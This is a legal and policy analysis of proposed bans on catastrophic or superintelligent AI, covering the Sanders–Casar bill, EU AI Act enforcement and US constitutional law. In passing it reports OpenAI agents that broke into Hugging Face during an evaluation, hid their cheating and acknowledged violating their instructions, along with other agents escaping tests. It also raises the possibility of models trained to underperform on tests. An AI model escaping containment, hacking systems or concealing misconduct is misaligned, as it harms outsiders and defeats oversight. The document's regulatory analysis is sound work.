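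The result also depends on how examiners divide work into domains. Suppose a model is superhuman in 20 branches of mathematics and programming but worse than people in 15 other occupations. If each branch counts as a domain, the model outperforms people in 20 of 35 domains. If mathematics and programming count as one domain each, it outperforms people in only two of 17.

The strongest models of late 2026 might well beat the average adult on most written tests. Some already outscored leading virologists on a demanding virology exam. But exams consist mostly of short, well-defined questions, while professionals also spend months on problems that nobody has defined. A prosecutor would have a plausible case under the easiest comparison but a difficult one under the hardest.

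No laboratory can safely test whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. Examiners could test the system's skill at parts of that task, such as hacking, persuasion, copying itself to other computers and designing pathogens, and then judge whether those skills together would be enough. The words "carry out" are also hard to apply. A model on an isolated computer may be able to write a plan but not execute it, while the same model with internet access and a bank account might do both. Its developer would argue that isolation keeps the system outside the definition. The government would answer that isolation doesn't change what the system is, just as locking a machine gun in a safe doesn't change what the gun is.

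The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities that might lead to superintelligence. Roll Call reports that they include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input.

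Some systems appear to have these characteristics already. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A coding agent that rewrites its own stored instructions modifies its functions in a limited sense. Pluribus, a 2019 poker program, deceived professional players by bluffing, though it used far too little computing power to count as advanced AI.

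Whether an AI system has the weapons precursor depends on how much uplift the law requires. The largest laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive, so unless the statute or the department sets a minimum, an examiner could cite it to support either answer.

Accounts differ on what would happen when a system displays a precursor. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, while Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. A broad list of precursors does little harm if they only lead to closer supervision, but if they trigger the ban, it could criminalize building systems that companies already run.

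The new department, advised by a board of scientists, would enforce the ban and could turn these phrases into tests with pass marks. But to convict, a jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that a system was superintelligent. Developers would also have a reason to make their models look weaker. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that the examiners did not know how to draw it out, or that someone trained the model to fail.

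### An ability that appears after training

A developer can only roughly predict a model's abilities before training it. Users discover some abilities months later, when they find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. A developer could therefore build a banned system by accident.

Federal machine gun law has already produced a similar case. Since 1986 it has barred private citizens from possessing newly made machine guns, however carefully they store them. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, and the owner said it had never fired that way while he had it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun.

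Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, executives could face prison if they went ahead after their own scientists had warned that the next model might have a banned capability. They probably would not if they had made a sensible forecast and run proper tests, and the result still surprised them.

The company would still have an illegal system on its computers. The department could order the company to disconnect the system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A developer that expected to lose its best model, and perhaps its charter, would have a strong reason not to check its models thoroughly. One remedy is a safe harbor, which would protect a company that reported the discovery within days and stopped using the model. The first draft of SB 1047 had a similar protection for honest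 mistakes.

Removing one ability from a model is harder than deleting the whole model. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several techniques for making language models forget information and reported in 2024 that the information mostly remained. They retrained the models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and recovered 88 percent of the original accuracy on the others.

The first summary's clause on systems that "can easily be modified" would have dealt with this problem. The machine gun statute similarly covers weapons that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court applied that clause to a gun that needed a full day's work in a properly equipped machine shop. An AI law could instead set a limit based on computing cost, for example by covering any model whose dangerous capabilities a competent engineer could restore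 for less than $100,000.

### Why draw a bright line?

Under a capability ban, a court does not have to estimate the probability of extinction, which the Hand formula requires and no witness can reliably supply. The court instead has to decide whether a model has a banned capability, such as being able to take over a network of test computers. That question is also hard, but researchers can test it by experiment.

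Under the ban, a developer also could not defend a superintelligent system by pointing to its filters, its medical benefits or a competitor about to release something similar. Sanders's office notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Casar objects to letting companies make that decision, each of which applies its own tolerance for risk.

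A statute has a better reason to ignore safeguards in this case than in most others. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous questions makes an ordinary chatbot safer. But if a system can outwit the people who guard it, testing the safeguards on weaker systems reveals little about whether they will hold. A court that weighed the risk remaining after safeguards would then be relying on protection that might fail.

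Some people in the industry accept this conclusion. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Scholz believes an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path.

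### The case against the ban

Del Schlangen objects, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by its sponsors' own account. He has a point about the precursors, because the sponsors said in their September release that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI. His objection is weaker against the ban on superintelligence, especially now that the sponsors have changed "match or exceed" to "exceeds". Congress could answer most of it by having precursors trigger supervision rather than a ban and by stating how much of each ability counts. Vague wording would also raise constitutional problems in a law that carries prison sentences.

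Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, calls a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake". In a statement from ITIF (2026), he argues that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Specialised tools can deliver some of them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, with less than a thousandth of the computing power at which the pause begins. But a general research assistant that reads papers, proposes experiments and writes software would probably need more than 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would delay it even if it were harmless. Castro's argument is therefore strongest against the pause, whose harms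 would begin immediately and have no fixed end.

Opponents also warn that development would continue in China or American companies would move abroad. The ban on acquiring and distributing superintelligence would keep a foreign system off the American market, but it would not protect Americans from a system that escaped or attacked from overseas. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy.

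Arms control is only a partial model for a ban on dangerous AI capabilities. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could count the missiles as the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. An AI model is a computer file, and nobody can judge its abilities from a satellite photograph. Inspectors could more easily count advanced chips and large data centers, but a treaty based on those would limit computing power and restrict capabilities only indirectly.

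Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wants "a more measured approach". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act offers one. According to its text on Congress.wiki, the federal testing programme would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and would develop options for preventing that, possibly including nationalisation. The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent framework within 360 days.

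Studying AI systems before banning any would give legislators evidence for a narrower ban. It would also leave the most dangerous systems legal while officials studied them, unless another law stopped their release.

### Lessons from cloning, guns and lasers

Britain's first restrictions on human cloning almost failed because of a definition. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and it forbade replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep put the nucleus of an adult cell into an unfertilised egg whose own nucleus they had removed, which involved neither fertilisation nor replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell.

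In November 2001 the High Court held that the 1990 act did not cover human embryos made in this way. Within three weeks Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". The House of Lords later interpreted the 1990 act broadly enough to cover such embryos, but judges may be less willing to interpret a statute so broadly when it carries 20 years in prison.

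The emergency law worked better because it banned a specific act that investigators could prove. Nobody is credibly known to have cloned a human being, though the definition is not the only reason, since cloning is difficult, often produces unhealthy animals and attracts few customers. Superintelligence would attract enormous investment, so developers would have far more reason to look for loopholes.

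Developers might find a loophole in any definition based on how a system works. American law defines a machine gun partly as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an attachment that uses a rifle's recoil to bump the trigger against the shooter's finger repeatedly, letting the rifle fire hundreds of rounds a minute. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the trigger moves for every shot. Similarly, if an AI law defined recursive self-improvement as a model changing its own weights, a developer could avoid the definition by having the model design and train a successor.

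The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It treats a loss of sight as seriously disabling if a person's vision is worse than 20/200 using both eyes, which an optician can check. But the ban depends on what the weapon's designers intended, so it permits lasers that blind people only as a side effect. A similar clause in an AI law would miss dangerous abilities that developers never meant to create.

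Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have mostly proposed broader language. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. A statute could use that condition to avoid a permanent ban, but it would have to name a body to decide when scientists agreed.

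Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to California Insider. Researchers can test, at least in part, whether an AI can escape oversight, but a judge would have to guess what "upend international stability" means. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence and would monitor and restrict its precursors, the same two-level plan as the American bill.

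In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that relies much less on defining intelligence. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins, and monitor those above 10²². This limit has the weaknesses of any compute threshold, but a developer could know before starting a run whether it was legal.

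## How do the European Union and other jurisdictions handle the same risk?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developers of the largest AI models to assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not ban creating such a risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act and since August 2026 has been able to have a dangerous model taken off the European market.

### What the AI Act prohibits

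Article 5 of the act bans certain uses of AI outright, regardless of safeguards. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, groups them in *Prohibited practices* as manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance. For example, employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions. Since 2 December 2026 the act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). None of the act's ten prohibitions concerns weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control.

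The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation is its closest equivalent to a ban on creating catastrophic risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers deceptive or subliminal techniques that distort people's decisions and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It would not cover a chatbot that helps a willing terrorist, because the chatbot has not manipulated him.

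The EU AI Act treats mass death as a "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no threshold for casualties or damage, so it can cover both a pandemic and a campaign of mass deception.

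Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. The rules would still not cover a specialised biology model if it was not general-purpose.

Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

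- to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its hardware from attack.

A developer that breaches Article 55, for example by ignoring the risk of a pandemic, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Fines for the banned practices, such as reading workers' emotions, are higher, at up to €35 million or 7 percent, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the prohibitions.

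### How the Code of Practice works

"Assess and mitigate" leaves a great deal open, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code explaining how developers can comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, cover catastrophic risk in the chapter on safety and security. A developer that follows it works through five steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, and describe how each could lead to harm.
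2. **Set acceptance criteria.** For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.
3. **Analyse the model.** The developer tests it, usually with independent evaluators as well, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the results with its criteria and leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss things and safeguards can fail.
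5. **Proceed only if it is.** Otherwise the developer must add safeguards, or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and then assess it again.

According to the law firm Kennedys, the developer should complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. The developer also sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, but does not need the office's approval to release it.

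Suppose a developer decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen is acceptable only if its filters survive 200 hours of expert attack. Testing shows that the model has that ability, and the experts break the filters in 40 hours. The code then requires the developer to fix the filters or make the risk acceptable in another way before releasing the model, developing it further or using it internally.

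### How close is this to a ban?

The fifth step reads much like SB 1047's prohibition, but the code is voluntary. By late July 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had signed nothing. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, but can choose another method of doing so.

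Article 55 itself sets no limit on the risk that may remain after mitigation. New York's first RAISE Act closed that gap with a separate ban on deployment. In Europe, the gap is narrower for companies that signed the code, because they have promised not to proceed if too much risk remains.

"Acceptable" also differs from "not unreasonable".

| | American bans on unreasonable risk | The EU code |
|---|---|---|
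| Who sets the limit | A judge or jury | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| When | After the state sues | Before release |
| Do benefits count? | Possibly | The acceptance step does not mention them |
| What if a developer skips a required test? | The state must still prove the danger | The omission can itself break Article 55 |

American courts have read "unreasonable risk" in several ways, and the code is closest to the reading that judges risk alone, although it also uses measurable limits. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, which gives no obvious reason to allow a higher limit for a model that cures diseases. A judge who weighed risks against benefits might have allowed the model with the 40-hour filters if its benefits were large enough.

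The code's weakness is that developers write their own criteria. A careless company could set its limits so high that no model would reach them and then report that every risk was acceptable. Neither an American judge nor the AI Office would have to accept those limits, but the office would have to notice the problem and be willing to dispute it with a company that knows much more about its own models.

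### What the Commission can do

The European Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and, if those are insufficient, test the model under Article 92. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). If its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate.

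These powers do not depend on an attack being imminent, as emergency orders under the American FRONTIER Act would.

A developer that refuses an Article 93 request faces a fine under Article 101 if it acted intentionally or negligently. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, while California's disclosure law allows at most $1 million per violation. But withdrawing a model under Article 93 removes it only from the EU market, and a virus someone designed with it in another country could still reach Europe.

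By early December 2026, the Commission had used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. It sent its first requests in late August, some about safety, security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

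The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests, and sent more questions on 6 November. It received their replies on 24 November and had not penalised either company, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

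### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that escapes from a contained test into the real world (MLex, 2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the main model involved had never been on sale.

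cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* interprets the exemption as covering the evaluation and the reporting duty as applying only to models already on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this breach, but that the law may not cover the next one. A Commission official took a middle position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but considers that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

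The Commission's argument is stronger than OpenAI's possible objection that a testing exemption is of little use if it disappears whenever a test goes wrong. The legislature kept real-world testing within the act, and an attack on a stranger's servers is at least as dangerous to outsiders as such testing. The agents also used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on the market, and Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development.

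The harm must also be serious. The act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Access to five datasets may not qualify. The code is clearer because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline for disruption of critical infrastructure is two days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

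OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI later filed a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although nobody had shown measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But when the Commission commented in September on another incident, known as RubyGems, OpenAI had not filed a formal report on it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

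Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the European Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that American state laws arguably did not cover the breach either, and propose a different test. They would require companies to report an event that is likely to change what officials believe about the risk, for example because it was unexpected or revealed a security failure. Companies would then have to report an escape even if it hurt nobody, and could not wait to see whether the damage became serious.

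### Military uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The act therefore does not cover a targeting system built only for an army, but it does cover a general-purpose model sold to both banks and a defense ministry. The exclusion can also apply to a foreign army's system, unlike the one in California's SB 53.

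### The precautionary principle

EU officials may restrict something before scientists have established how dangerous it is. The EU's treaties mention this precautionary principle only in connection with the environment, but EU courts also apply it to public health and safety.

In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. The manufacturer sued and lost. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court held that officials need a proper scientific assessment and may not act on mere conjecture, but they do not have to wait until the risk is fully apparent.

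The principle has limits. In *BASF Agro v Commission* (2018), an EU court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not assessed their cost.

This approach could matter for AI because the evidence is uncertain. An EU court might accept even the inconclusive laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices as part of a wider assessment, if the Commission had also considered what Europeans would lose without the model.

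The precautionary principle mostly changes how much the European Commission must prove, and only sometimes shifts the burden of proof to producers. In a 2000 policy paper, the Commission said that producers bear this burden where the law requires approval before sale, as it does for medicines and pesticides, but that no general rule puts it on them elsewhere. The AI Act requires no such approval for frontier models, so the Commission must justify a restriction. Developers must supply some of the evidence, however, by testing their models and handing over the results when asked.

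### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The act does not define an unacceptable risk. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. Like the EU, South Korea excludes systems used only for defense or national security.

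China has no statute that forbids creating a catastrophic AI risk. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and could escape human control, but it is guidance. Under binding rules from 2023, public generative AI services must pass a security assessment and register with the government if they could influence public opinion. Officials can therefore block a release, but the rules mostly concern content and do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

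The British government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, but it does not appear to have introduced a bill by early December 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' consent.

An older British law comes close to a ban on creating risk. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses without exposing the public to health or safety risks, so far as is "reasonably practicable". A breach is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum over its poorly maintained cooling towers, without proof that anyone had breathed in the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease.

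Once prosecutors prove the risk, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. English courts also apply a stricter test than the Hand formula, because an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Hand formula would not require a $150 million safeguard that would prevent $128 million of expected harm, but English law probably would. Nobody appears to have used the 1974 act against an AI developer, and a prosecutor would first have to convince a jury that the model exposed the public to a real rather than hypothetical danger.

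## Would a prohibition survive a constitutional challenge?

British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so a developer charged under the 1974 act could argue only about what it means. In the United States, judges can refuse to enforce a statute that violates the Constitution, and AI companies have begun asking them to. No court appears to have ruled on a ban on catastrophic AI risk, because no such ban has taken effect, so predictions have to rest on older cases and on lawsuits against other AI laws.

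### Vagueness

The Constitution's due process clauses bar governments from punishing people under a law so unclear that nobody can tell what it prohibits, or so loose that officials can enforce it as they please.

An Illinois village once required shops to have a licence to sell goods "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes complained that it could not tell which goods this covered. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), reasoning that economic rules may be less precise than other laws because businesses can study them before acting and ask officials what they mean. Civil laws may also be less precise than criminal ones because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. Requiring knowledge or intent also helps a law survive a vagueness challenge, because people are then less likely to break it unawares.

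A civil ban on unreasonable risk fits this reasoning well. It would apply to a handful of rich companies with their own lawyers and scientists, and judges have applied the word "unreasonable" in negligence cases for well over a century. A state could strengthen its position by letting developers ask the attorney general for an opinion before releasing a system.

Developers would rely on *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which it defined to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court struck down that clause as too vague because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, guess how dangerous it was, and then decide without guidance how much danger was too much. A developer would argue that a judge assessing a frontier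 model must make the same guesses about how strangers will use it.

But the Court added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. A judge in an AI case would have a real model, its test results and the developer's safeguards to consider, so a civil ban would probably survive. The developer's argument is stronger when the feared harm is closer to extinction than to a chemical attack, because nobody has a test for extinction.

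A criminal ban would be less secure. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. Yet in *Nash v. United States* (1913), it had allowed criminal antitrust charges that depended on whether a company had restrained trade unduly. Justice Holmes wrote that the law often makes a person's fate depend on judging a matter of degree correctly. Requiring proof of recklessness would help a criminal ban survive.

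The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence carries prison sentences and depends on whether a system beats humans in "most domains". Unless the statute specifies which humans and which domains, a judge might well find it too vague, or uphold it by applying it only to systems that nearly everyone would call superintelligent. Regulations that named the tests and thresholds before any prosecution would remove most of the problem. The bill's pause on training above 10²⁵ operations is much clearer, although lawyers could still argue about when its "clear rules" are in place.

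Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, as unconstitutionally vague. The company objected that the act left terms undefined for the attorney general to fill in later (Cahill, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). It included "algorithmic discrimination" among those terms, although the statute did define it, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the act before any judge ruled on the claim.

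### Are weights and answers speech?

In the 1990s the federal government required a licence to export encryption software, and counted posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that source code is speech, because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much power to suppress it. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

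*Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor's encryption programs, is still good law in the Sixth Circuit. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what the code does if the rule passes intermediate scrutiny. To pass, the rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

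Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code. A programmer can learn a method by reading code, but nobody reads hundreds of billions of numbers that way. Researchers do study weights, but mostly by running the model. A ban on publishing weights because of what the model can do would therefore probably face intermediate scrutiny at most.

The text a model produces is harder to classify. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself. A federal trial judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show. Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that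 remains true if the platform leaves the choice to AI. xAI cited *Moody* in its Colorado complaint.

The level of First Amendment protection may well depend on how the AI system could cause harm. An agent that breaks into a power grid is not communicating with anybody, so a ban on releasing it resembles a ban on a burglar's tool. But if a law forbids a chatbot because it teaches someone to enhance a virus, the law looks like a restriction on content. Such restrictions normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use narrowly drawn means.

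A law subject to strict scrutiny is hard to defend. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana barred the state from enforcing its law on political deepfakes against a campaign group that had added pride flags and pronouns to photographs of candidates. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found the law too broad.

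A government defending an AI ban would cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that makes it a crime to help foreign terrorist groups, even by teaching them peaceful skills such as how to petition the United Nations. The Court applied a demanding test but still deferred to the government's predictions about national security. The developer would answer that the law covered help to groups the government had named in advance, whereas a chatbot answers questions from the general public.

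A more recent case, *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), also favors the government. Congress had forbidden American companies to distribute TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it. The Supreme Court assumed the law burdened speech but upheld it unanimously under intermediate scrutiny, because the law addressed a foreign government's access to data rather than what anyone said on the app.

A ban on unreasonable risk would probably pass intermediate scrutiny because it takes safeguards into account, stopping a release only when filters and access controls are not enough. It could also pass strict scrutiny, but the state would need good evidence that no milder rule would work for the particular model. A capability ban is less precise because it applies no matter how good the safeguards are. Its defenders would have to convince a judge that nobody can trust safeguards around a superintelligent system.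 The pause above 10²⁵ operations would be the hardest to defend as a speech regulation, since it would stop many models that pose no serious danger. The government's best reply is that training a model is not speech, an argument that remains untested.

Laws that require official permission before release are harder to defend, because courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Even so, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge blocked a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ruling was correct.

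The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could raise the same issue. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the exception for constitutional claims covers claims that the emergency section, or the commerce secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. It does not mention claims that a particular order suppresses speech. Under a narrow reading, a developer with such a claim would have to wait for a final order, but a judge might read the exception broadly to avoid the problem.

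### The pending speech cases

A Minnesota law is the closest thing to an AI capability ban now in litigation. Since 1 August 2026 it has banned "nudification" technology, which makes realistic intimate images from ordinary pictures, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted speech because of its content. The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The company has appealed, so the case may yet show how courts treat a ban on what an AI system can produce.

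In another case, xAI is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny and let the law stand for now. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that California wants the Ninth Circuit to use a more lenient test, while xAI wants strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

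A broad victory for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would not directly invalidate a ban on dangerous releases, because such a ban does not compel speech. But an attorney general enforcing the ban would lose the published frameworks and test reports that might have revealed the danger, and would have to demand evidence through a lawsuit or investigation.

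### One state's ban and the national market

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause.

California forbids the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Nearly all of California's pork comes from elsewhere, so out-of-state farmers bore most of the cost. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the farmers' challenge by five votes to four. All nine justices agreed that a state law is not automatically invalid because it changes how businesses operate in other states.

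A state could therefore forbid developers from offering a dangerous model to its residents, no matter where they trained it. Such a ban would treat local and outside companies alike. California is in an even stronger position because several leading developers work there, and a state has wide power over what companies do inside its borders.

Developers could still argue that the burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Five justices in *Ross* thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Barrett, voted for California anyway because she saw no way to weigh a moral objection to cruelty against dollars. Judges are more used to weighing deaths, so this balancing would matter more in an AI case. But preventing thousands of deaths is also a much larger local benefit.

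Open models are the difficult case. A developer that sells access through its own servers can block customers in New York, at least roughly, but one that publishes weights cannot keep them out of a single state. A New York ban on publishing a model would therefore apply in practice to the whole country. *Ross* left open whether a state may directly regulate transactions that take place entirely elsewhere. If a Texas company published weights from Texas, New York would have to argue that making them available to New Yorkers was a transaction in New York.

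xAI made a similar complaint about Colorado, where a single affected resident could bring a system under the law. That claim, too, ended without a ruling. A capability ban raises the same questions as a risk standard, except that a state that forbids merely building a system can hardly enforce the rule beyond its own borders.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it denied certain federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast reports. The Department of Justice set up the task force the following month in a memorandum that lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the grounds for suing.

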